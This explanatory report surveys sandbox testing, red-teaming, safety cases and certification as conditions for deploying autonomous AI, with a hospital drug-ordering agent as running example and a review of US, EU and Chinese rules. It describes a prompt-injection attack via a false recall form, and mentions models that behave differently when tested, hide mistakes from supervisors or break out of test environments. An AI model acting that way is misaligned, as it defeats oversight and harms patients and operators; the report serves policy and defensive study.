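# Sandbox Tests, Red-Teaming and Certification as Conditions for Deploying Autonomous AI Systems

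## The three requirements and how they fit together

A pre-deployment requirement for an AI system is a rule that nobody may put the system to real use until its developer has produced specified evidence or a specified body has agreed. Medicines and aircraft have long been subject to such rules. They became a practical question for AI once companies began to sell systems that act, such as robots, self-driving vehicles, and software agents that write code, place orders and send messages.

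Most proposals draw on three requirements. The developer may have to demonstrate the system in a sandbox, a bounded and monitored environment in which its mistakes do no outside harm. It may have to allow red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. Or it may need a certificate, a formal statement by an authorised body that a named system meets a named standard. Sandbox tests and red-teaming produce evidence that the authorised body can use to decide whether to issue the certificate, which permits deployment.

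### Autonomy and deployment

An autonomous AI system takes a series of actions towards a goal, in software or in the physical world, without a person approving each one. Lawmakers have not settled on a term for such systems. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that processes input from its environment and takes actions that may affect it, but notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition. The Commission holds that the EU's AI Act still covers agents because they fall under the Act's broad definition of an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says agents stand out in practice because they call tools on their own, plan in several steps, interact with their surroundings and adapt as they go.

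In an international statement of research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that agents differ from earlier generative models simply in being able to act. An agent's wrong step takes effect without anyone having to rely on it, unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, and the agent's next step builds on that error. Testers therefore have to follow whole runs of actions, where they could once mark single answers.

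Most agents run on a general-purpose model that another company may have built. Models at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time are called frontier models. An agent is the model together with its instructions, tools and permissions. Much of the later dispute is about whether a regulator should examine the model or the whole agent.

Deployment means putting a system to real use. A company that lets an agent write and run code in its own research division has deployed it in the ordinary sense, but the law may not count this as deployment. The AI Act's definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, separate "placing on the market" from "putting into service", and the second term includes supply for the provider's own use. Even so, Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that American and European rules concentrate on release to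 outside customers and leave gaps through which internal systems could escape oversight. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier models, partly closes these gaps. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

### One agent, three checks

Suppose a hospital wants a software agent to reorder its medicines. The agent reads stock levels and supplier messages, forecasts what the wards will use, compares prices, and places orders without a pharmacist approving each one. A ward could run out of a drug if the agent orders too little, and the hospital could pay for counterfeits if a fraudster manipulates it.

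For the sandbox demonstration, the developer builds a copy of the hospital's stock system and connects it to simulated suppliers. The agent sends orders exactly as it would in real use, but no money moves. The testers run a year of demand through the copy in a few days. They include a bad flu season, a supplier that ships half of what the hospital ordered, and another that confirms late.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives a formal model of the sandbox and lists four mechanisms an environment must have to count as one: isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. In the hospital's case, the simulated suppliers provide the isolation. A log records every order alongside the data the agent had seen when placing it, a switch lets the testers halt a run, and a saved file ties the log to the exact version of the agent.

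The hospital gets a record of the agent's behaviour under known conditions. The record might show that the agent kept all 900 medicines above their minimum levels through the simulated winter, and that it tended to order twice when a confirmation came late. The testers can rerun the same simulated week to check a repair. The simulation provides no evidence about situations that nobody thought to include.

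Members of a red team first pick a harm, then look for a way to bring it about. The practice comes from cybersecurity, as Andrew Eichen explained in a 2024 article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". Red teams testing chatbots mostly write prompts meant to draw out harmful text, but those testing an agent can also tamper with what the agent reads.

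The red team tests the hospital's agent by planting false instructions in supplier messages. A line in one delivery notice falsely states that the manufacturer has recalled a brand of insulin and that hospitals must order the replacement from a new address. Security researchers call this prompt injection: hijacking an agent through instructions hidden in its input. Singh and colleagues point out that the instructions can arrive through tools and retrieved content, so an attacker doesn't need access to the agent. Suppose the agent ignores the line in the body of an email but obeys it in an attached recall form. The red team adds that failure to its list, with the wording of the form and the steps to reproduce the result.

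Red-teaming can prove that a system has a weakness but not that it has none, because what a team finds depends on its skills, its access and the hours it spends.

Both kinds of test share another difficulty called evaluation awareness, which means that a model may recognise or suspect that it is being tested. If the simulated suppliers all answer within a second and never make a spelling mistake, the agent has clues that it would not get in a real hospital, and it may behave differently as a result.

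The certificate is based on evidence already gathered through the sandbox tests and red-teaming. An assessor, a person or body outside the developer that tests or audits a system, reads the sandbox record and the red team's list, checks the repairs, and recommends or decides what the hospital may do. For example, the certificate might permit version 2.3 of the agent to place orders of up to €5,000 each with the hospital's existing suppliers. A system's operating envelope is the set of tasks, tools, permissions and conditions for which it has approval.

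The certificate needs to cap the daily total as well as each order, because a cap on each order does little if the agent can place forty orders of €4,900 in a morning. The rule about known suppliers deals with the insulin trick. An agent that falls for the false recall still cannot buy from the new address, provided that the hospital's payment system, rather than the agent, enforces the list. The certificate includes the version number because the testers examined version 2.3, and if the developer swaps in a new underlying model, the old record describes a different agent.

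Lawmakers can impose any of the three requirements without the others. They can require red-teaming but let the developer decide whether to release the system. An authority can certify a system on paperwork alone, though a hospital would learn little about the system from such a certificate.

### Two things called a sandbox

"Sandbox" also has a legal meaning. A regulatory sandbox is an arrangement for trying out a product under a regulator's supervision, and it need not involve a technical sandbox. The idea came from British financial regulation in 2016, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. Under the AI Act, a company and an authority agree on a plan, and the company then develops and tests its system for a limited time, sometimes in real-world conditions. Entry is voluntary. Spain opened its sandbox in 2025 with 12 AI systems that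 the Act classes as "high-risk", meaning their uses can seriously affect health, safety or basic rights. The other member states have until August 2027 to have a sandbox running, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The hospital could use both kinds of sandbox. After the trial on the copied stock system, it might agree with a regulator to let the agent place real orders for one ward for three months, with a pharmacist watching. Real patients would then depend on those orders, which a technical sandbox is meant to prevent, but the hospital would learn how real suppliers behave.

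The two kinds of sandbox also produce different records. A technical sandbox produces logs, traces and recorded faults, while a regulatory sandbox produces plans, approvals and reports. Singh and colleagues warn that these regulatory documents cannot by themselves validate a system technically or assure anyone that it is safe to deploy. A vendor that advertises that its agent "went through a sandbox" may mean either kind, so a buyer should ask which.

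### The safety case

Deciding whether to deploy a system takes more than a sandbox log and a list of failures. Someone has to use them to make an argument, usually a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, healthcare and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted it.

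At the top of a safety case stands a claim. For the hospital it could read: version 2.3 can order medicines here, within its limits, without putting patients or the hospital's money at unacceptable risk. The developer breaks this down into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to rest on evidence:

- The agent keeps stock above the minimum in normal and difficult periods. The sandbox record supports this.
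- Outsiders cannot steer it into buying the wrong drug or paying the wrong seller. Here the evidence is the red team's list, together with a second round of attacks after the repairs.
- When it does go wrong, the loss stays small. This rests on the payment system, which refuses orders over the cap whatever the agent tries to do.

The last claim is the most reliable of the three because it does not depend on predicting how the agent will behave. It is limited, though, because a spending cap protects the budget but does not help a ward that has run out of insulin.

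A good safety case also records the possibilities that would undermine it, which specialists call defeaters. For the hospital, they would include the possibility that the simulated suppliers were too orderly, that the red team wrote only in English, or that the agent behaved well because it recognised the test. Each defeater needs either an answer or an admission that the risk remains. The authority can then accept the case, reject it, or narrow the operating envelope to what the evidence covers, for instance by leaving insulin to the pharmacist.

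*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a fuller example, a safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. It covers harm through the code that goes into the company's product separately from harm through all other code. Managers must decide whether to fund further work, not whether to release the agent. Its claim is therefore only that the company could make a case for safe deployment later, once it has put the specified controls in place and the evidence has met its objectives. Certification could also match the claim to the decision, because a three-month trial on one ward needs a weaker argument than unsupervised use in forty hospitals.

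Safety cases have two weaknesses. First, developers write them, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes, so the party with the most to gain from approval also frames the argument. Outside assessors could remedy this if they have the access and skill to find defeaters that the developer left out. Second, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, and that agents offer none of these. The hospital can set the boundary itself by limiting what the agent may touch, but it cannot list every way a language model can fail.

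### Degrees of legal force

Governments can give the same tests very different legal weight. The options form a rough scale based on who has the power to stop a deployment.

Voluntary testing is at the weak end of the range. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites American developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House, agreeing to hire external auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that these pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

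The next requirement is disclosure. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Nobody has to approve the report. It has force because customers, journalists and prosecutors can use what the developer has published.

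Under self-declaration, the law sets requirements and the developer itself vouches that the system meets them. The CE marking on European goods works this way for many products, with the maker affixing it and taking responsibility for it. The marking rests on a conformity assessment, the EU's procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. For some products the maker must bring in an outside assessor, called a "notified body" in EU law, which can refuse a certificate. The strictest option is government approval, where a public authority must agree before anyone may deploy a system, as medicines regulators do with new drugs. A power to block is slightly weaker, because deployment can go ahead unless the government objects. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that American senators have drafted such a power.

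Whether a test is legally required is a poor guide to how thorough it is. A voluntary audit by a skilled team with full access to a model may find more than a compulsory form that the developer fills in alone. But the developer can end a voluntary audit when it becomes inconvenient.

The table covers general AI rules. Vehicles and medical devices are also subject to older product laws, which have their own checks. The entries for Britain and China draw on IAPP's 2024 survey, which describes a voluntary code in Britain and compulsory safety testing in China. Providers of many public generative AI services in China must also file with the authorities.

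| Jurisdiction | Place on the scale, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary testing at federal level; disclosure in California |
| European Union | Compulsory testing and disclosure for the most capable general-purpose models; self-declaration and outside certificates for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing |
| China | Compulsory testing, and filing that comes close to government approval, for many public generative AI services |

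People disagree about what a country should require, and five views dominate the debate. Some want the government to approve the most capable systems before release, as it does with medicines. Others want independent certifiers to do this under state supervision. A third group would certify each use, such as ordering medicines in a hospital, rather than the underlying model. A fourth opposes any mandatory check before release and would rely on liability and on action after harm appears. Finally, some researchers doubt that any test available today can show that the most capable systems are safe to release, whoever runs it.

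## The case for government approval before release

Supporters of government approval point out that developers cannot undo some releases. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and the model runs on), it cannot get the copies back. Even a model kept on the company's own servers can do harm before anyone switches it off.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, was the first full statement of the argument for government approval. It argues that dangerous capabilities can appear in a frontier model unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what its model can do. It adds that after release, users find ways around the model's safeguards and the capabilities spread to other people. The paper treats industry self-regulation as a useful start, but calls for governments to help set standards, require developers to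 register and report, and enforce compliance. It considers licensing as one means of enforcement.

Courts usually deal with dangerous products after they cause harm, by making the manufacturer pay. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to what the company is worth, and a disaster could cost far more than that.

Developers also have reasons to release early. In September 2026, Senator Brian Schatz asked the Senate whether companies heading for the biggest stock-market flotations in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Senator Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) makes a similar point about social media, arguing that Congress failed by leaving companies to police themselves. A company that spends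 three extra months on testing also gives its rivals three months to win its customers. If the law makes them all wait, none loses ground by being careful. That may be one reason some developers want regulation. OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate's talks on a safety bill, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

Finally, only a government can compel a developer to hand over a model or forbid its release; an auditor paid by the developer has neither power. Governments also hold secrets that testers need. To judge whether a model gives correct advice on building a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the correct answer, and few people outside government may lawfully know it.

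On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate asking for binding safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for the states to go further than Congress (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. They cited whistleblowers' accounts and incidents that summer involving several AI agents at once, and called the risks catastrophic and "plausibly existential". They did not ask for licensing, and private auditors applying government standards would meet their demands, so the letter is weaker evidence of support for government approval than its range of signatories suggests.

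### The drug-approval model

Supporters most often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the FDA evidence of safety before it sold a new drug, but it could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept sending the application back for lack of evidence. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe malformations in thousands of babies, few of them American. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval and prove that a drug is both safe and effective.

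The two laws differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. An overworked agency lets products through if it has the power to object, but delays them if it must approve them first. The AI bills now before Congress involve the same choice.

A company submits its plans to the FDA before it tests a drug on people. It then runs trials in stages, from a few dozen volunteers up to hundreds or thousands of patients. The agency reviews the results and approves the drug for named conditions, with a label that gives doses and warnings. It can withdraw the approval later.

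Cole Salvador adapted this sequence to AI in *Certified Safe* (2024). His scheme covers only the largest projects. A developer needs approval before a large training run and again before deployment, and monitoring continues afterwards. The first approval has no exact counterpart in medicine, where nobody needs permission to synthesise a molecule. It makes sense for AI because somebody can steal a dangerous model, or the model can cause damage inside the company, while officials are still deciding whether to allow deployment. Salvador acknowledges that developers may deploy without permission, that it is hard to specify what makes a model ready, and that experiments on models are unreliable.

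Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments plus a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They think a simple version would suit frontier AI badly because regulators would struggle to define the product and nobody can put sound probabilities on the harms. The risks can also spread from one place to another, and several parties share the work of building and running a system. With the hospital's agent, for example, it isn't obvious whether the model's supplier, the agent's developer or the hospital should apply for approval, or what the approval should cover.

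The analogy with drug approval holds best on the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that its product is safe enough, rather than the FDA having to show that it is dangerous. A drug's label also resembles an autonomous system's operating envelope, because the approval covers stated uses at stated doses. The regulator does not need to run the trials itself if it can demand the data and reject a badly designed trial.

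The history of medicines is a good argument for making developers supply evidence, but it does not establish which evidence would be good enough to approve an AI system. The FDA approves toxic cancer drugs because untreated cancer is worse. A general-purpose model treats no particular disease, so a regulator has no single benefit to set against the risk. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

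### S. 2938, clause by clause

Members of Congress proposed bills of this kind before 2025. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The best-known proposal is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

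Section 3 covers any AI system whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would have to run nonstop for almost four months to reach that number. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it, so the threshold could easily go out of date.

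The same section defines deployment as giving anyone access to the system outside the developer's custody, which includes open-source release but not internal use. The bill partly makes up for excluding internal use by defining a developer as anyone who owns a covered system, substantially modifies one, or takes steps to begin a training run for one, so the duty to take part in testing can begin long before a release.

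The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario very broadly, including any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that would cover the hospital's agent ordering the same drug twice, if the agent ran on a model above the threshold. Under the bill, the programme should also estimate the likelihood of damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets, and red-teaming offers little help with those estimates.

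Section 4 contains the obligations. A developer must take part in the programme and, when the Secretary asks, hand over whatever the programme needs. The list includes:

- the system's code and the data used in training
- the model weights
- the interface engine, or whatever else puts the system into operation
- details of the training process and the model's architecture

Few outside testers get access to a model's weights. With them, government testers could remove the model's safeguards and measure what it can do without them, or look for signs of deception inside the network. They would also hold some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world, and anyone who broke into their department's systems could steal several companies' models at once.

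Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying with these duties. The penalty is at least $1 million for each day of violation, with no stated maximum. A developer in breach for a year would owe at least $365 million, which the largest companies could afford but would ruin many start-ups.

Section 5 requires the department to offer standardised and classified evaluations within 90 days of the law's enactment. Its testing methods must match or exceed the jailbreaks (techniques for defeating a model's safeguards) that it expects in the real world. Its red teams need expertise "comparable to sophisticated malicious actors", which is a demanding standard, since a state intelligence service can spend months on one target. The department must also arrange independent and blind assessments as far as feasible, and give each developer a formal report on the risks found.

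The bill requires developers to participate before deployment, but release does not depend on the contents of that report. No clause sets a pass mark or empowers the Secretary to refuse release, so a developer that had taken part and supplied the materials could lawfully release a model that failed every test. The bill contains no required safety criteria, although Nextgov's early coverage, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), reported that AI systems could not enter commerce until they met such criteria.

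The bill also leaves unclear what counts as participation. If a developer must complete the tests, a slow department could delay a release for months, because the bill sets no deadline for testing. If enrolling and answering requests is enough, a model could reach the public before testing is finished.

A failing report would still have consequences. The developer would find it hard to plead ignorance in court, and directors or insurers might refuse to go ahead. The sponsors also meant the programme to be a first stage. Within 360 days, the Secretary must send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing, and must update it every year. The programme lapses after seven years unless Congress renews it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fears that AI far more capable than people would be catastrophic. Its review, *The Hawley-Blumenthal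 AI Risk Evaluation Act*, welcomes this part of the bill, including its provision for considering even nationalisation of the technology.

S. 2938 went to the Senate's commerce committee the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's page tracking the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), lists that referral as the latest action.

### Approval without a statute

In 2026 the American government began to hold back models without any such law, as the Center for American Progress describes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 2 June the president signed the executive order on voluntary testing, which disclaims any compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners,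 saying the government had requested this. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. In August it reportedly completed a framework for such reviews, which it has kept secret.

The think tank infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The dates fit, though OpenAI described its decision as part of its ongoing work with the government.

Supporters of approval can take some encouragement from these events, because a government held back a leading model and the delay lasted less than two weeks. But nobody outside the administration knows what standard the model had to meet, or whether there was one. Without a published test, a company cannot tell a safety decision from a political one. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts when it imposed the controls. The think tank worries that a president could delay one company's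 model while favouring a competitor.

It accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, and argues that Congress should authorise temporary restrictions subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) announced a letter in which five Democratic senators made similar complaints, questioning the administration's opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security.

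### The Senate negotiations of 2026

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, proposed two bills within a few months. The first, the Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061), from July, defines a frontier model as a model, or a combination of models, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that somebody could modify to do so (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, would maintain the tests for deciding which models qualify.

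The Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their model weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available (PolicyRisk, 2026). The NSA could then offer only guidance. *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. S. 2938 also compels access and leaves the release decision to the developer.

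Warner's second bill went further. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would write enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

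Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee, objected. The defeat therefore shows little about how many senators would have voted for the bill. Hawley, for one, had called in a newspaper article that same day for compulsory testing before deployment.

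According to Roll Call, Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with what he called a patchwork of state rules, warned against legislating in haste, and described AI as a race with China.

If officials must persuade a court before they can stop a release, the government carries the burden of proof, and for a new model it may have little evidence beyond a few weeks of tests. Under drug-style approval, the developer must persuade officials, so a lack of evidence keeps the model off the market. Requiring a judge's approval to block a release would protect companies from the arbitrary treatment that critics saw in the summer's export controls. Congress could provide much of that protection by letting officials decide first and giving the company a quick appeal,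 which is closer to what the Center for American Progress proposes.

Cruz was preparing his own bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that sources considered the bill the only option with a chance before 2027. According to Stan, the draft contained the power to block unsafe models, a duty of care for AI companies and a provision overriding state AI laws. That last provision explains why the coalition insisted, in its letter two days after Stan's article, that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

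By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the elections, and Cruz said any committee session on the bill would have to wait until the weeks between the elections and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### Bills since the November elections

The proposals that followed the elections were stronger. On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Celeste Maloy, the Republican, argues more mildly that companies should be able to show they have done their homework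 before a system goes into wide use. The sponsors released draft text on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act a day later, according to press releases that Targeted News Service carried.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two bills with a revised version of Democratic representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Both the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent verification organisations, and the FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

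The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before release and also before internal use, which S. 2938's definition of deployment leaves out. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research.

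| Proposal | Before release, the developer must | What the government can then do |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (September 2025) | Take part in federal testing | Issue a report |
| S. 5061 (July 2026) | Give the NSA access for 21 days | Offer guidance |
| Warner's floor bill (September 2026) | Give an AI Safety Board access for 45 days | Enforce technical standards |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | Undergo government tests and meet federal standards | Block the release |
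| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Obtain approval | Refuse approval |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three December proposals, but they object to its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government would have to write the standards and hire people able to apply them.

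Democrats take control of Congress in January. President Trump, who could veto any of these bills, has so far preferred voluntary commitments such as the accord he signed with AI companies in September.

### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have required a security assessment before the launch of any public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means most chatbots. The provider must also file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing is not officially a licence, but the provider cannot lawfully launch the service until the regulator accepts it.

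China's cybersecurity standards committee set pass marks for the assessment in 2024, whereas S. 2938 has none. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from content that offends against "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It must draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer. The 5 per cent limit stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

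By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services, 238 of them that year. Another 105 applications that only called on a model already on file had gone through a lighter registration with local authorities. The state examines the model thoroughly once and requires much less of companies that build on it, which is one way to address the problem of defining the product.

The Chinese system shows that a government can put hundreds of models through a compulsory check without shutting down its industry. The Center for American Progress counts the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the developers of frontier models. The system is much weaker evidence that approval prevents catastrophes, because the test questions mostly concern what a model says. A model could get a perfect score and still follow a false instruction hidden in a supplier's email. The measures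 also exempt organisations that do not offer their systems to the public, so a hospital in Shanghai could let an agent order its medicines without filing.

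## The case for independent certifiers under public supervision

Supporters of independent certifiers argue that specialist bodies should do the testing, while the government decides what the tests must establish and supervises the testers. A regulator can use a bank of test questions to check what a chatbot says, but it takes scarcer skills to judge whether an agent could break into a power company's network, or would hide a mistake from the people supervising it. Many people with those skills work for the developers, at salaries that a government department cannot match. Developers also release new models faster than agencies write rules.

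Supporters of independent certifiers doubt that a bigger public budget would solve the problem. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favour of licensing private verifiers, rejects just paying the Commerce Department's testing centre to do the job, arguing that the tests do not exist yet. If nobody knows how to measure a danger, several competing teams may find a method sooner than one agency whose procedure is already set by regulation.

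The point about staff is weaker than it looks, because a state can build a skilled testing team if it pays for one. Britain set up a government body in 2023, now the AI Security Institute, which hired senior researchers from leading AI companies and tests frontier models. The lack of settled methods is harder to fix, but it hurts private testers too. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

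### Regulatory markets

The theory behind this view comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Their *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes a market in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits. Each company that builds or deploys AI must buy regulatory services from one of these regulators. The regulator decides how to achieve the outcomes, whether by inspections, monitoring software or rules of its own, and the government checks that the outcomes are met.

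Suppose a government set a maximum rate of drug shortages for hospitals that let AI agents order their medicines. One private regulator might require a pharmacist to review a random tenth of orders. Another might sell software that checks every order before it is sent. The hospital could choose whichever was cheaper or less of a nuisance, and both regulators would have to meet the same target.

Hadfield and Clark stress that the regulators do not compete on how well they achieve the public's goals. The government has to hold them all to the same standard, because the developers who hire them have a reason to want weaker regulation. Unlike a hospital that buys a bad scanner, a developer that buys a lax inspection may be pleased with it. The scheme therefore depends on the government noticing when a regulator falls short and revoking its licence.

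Officials could judge a private regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes per million miles, but catastrophes are too rare for such a measure. A regulator whose clients have never helped anyone start an epidemic may be excellent or merely lucky, and the government cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out. It would have to check in other ways, such as retesting a sample of the models that the regulator had passed, or submitting a model with a known flaw to see whether the regulator found it. Both checks require skilled testers on the public payroll, though fewer than the government would need if it did all the testing itself.

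In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) accept that the approach will not always work, but they urge governments to make room for it quickly. They see an advantage for companies that sell in several countries, since private regulators could tailor their services to each government's demands without the governments first agreeing on a common rule. The idea has also attracted former opponents of regulation. In 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had long wanted to leave AI to the industry, called for a market of companies that test AI systems.

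The closest American bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, they took it from a seven-week-old, 269-page discussion draft on AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a federal law overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cybersecurity had motivated her.

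Under their bill, licensed verifiers would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report to the Commerce Department's testing centre at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The bill includes the licences that Hadfield and Clark wanted, but without a binding federal safety standard it lacks the public target. Private verifiers would therefore decide how much risk is acceptable, a political decision that Hadfield and Clark assign to governments.

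### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body instead of a market of certifiers. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for American securities firms. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but later a model would have to pass before it could enter the US market.

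FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 firms. A firm must normally join before it can deal in securities with the public, and members' fees pay for much of FINRA's work. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, fines them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves the rules and hears appeals.

A body of this kind can pay market salaries without waiting for Congress to appropriate the money. Because there is only one, a developer that dislikes its standards cannot switch to a more lenient certifier. However, nobody else has a commercial reason to develop better tests.

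The analogy fits less well in other respects. FINRA mainly licenses firms and brokers and polices their conduct. It does not decide whether a particular share is safe to sell, whereas Hassabis's body would eventually pass or fail each model. That makes his plan close to drug approval, with a private organisation in place of the agency. FINRA can also lose a securities firm with little effect on its budget, but perhaps half a dozen companies would pay for most of an AI body's work, and each would know that the body depended on its money.

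American law also limits what a private regulator may do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private body that tried to keep a model off the market would presumably face the same objection, so a public agency would have to review its decisions quickly and have the expertise to do so.

June's executive order also invites developers to share their models for 30 days. Earlier drafts asked for 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A month is enough to run existing tests on a finished model, but it leaves little time to develop a new test if the first results look strange, or for the developer to retrain and resubmit the model.

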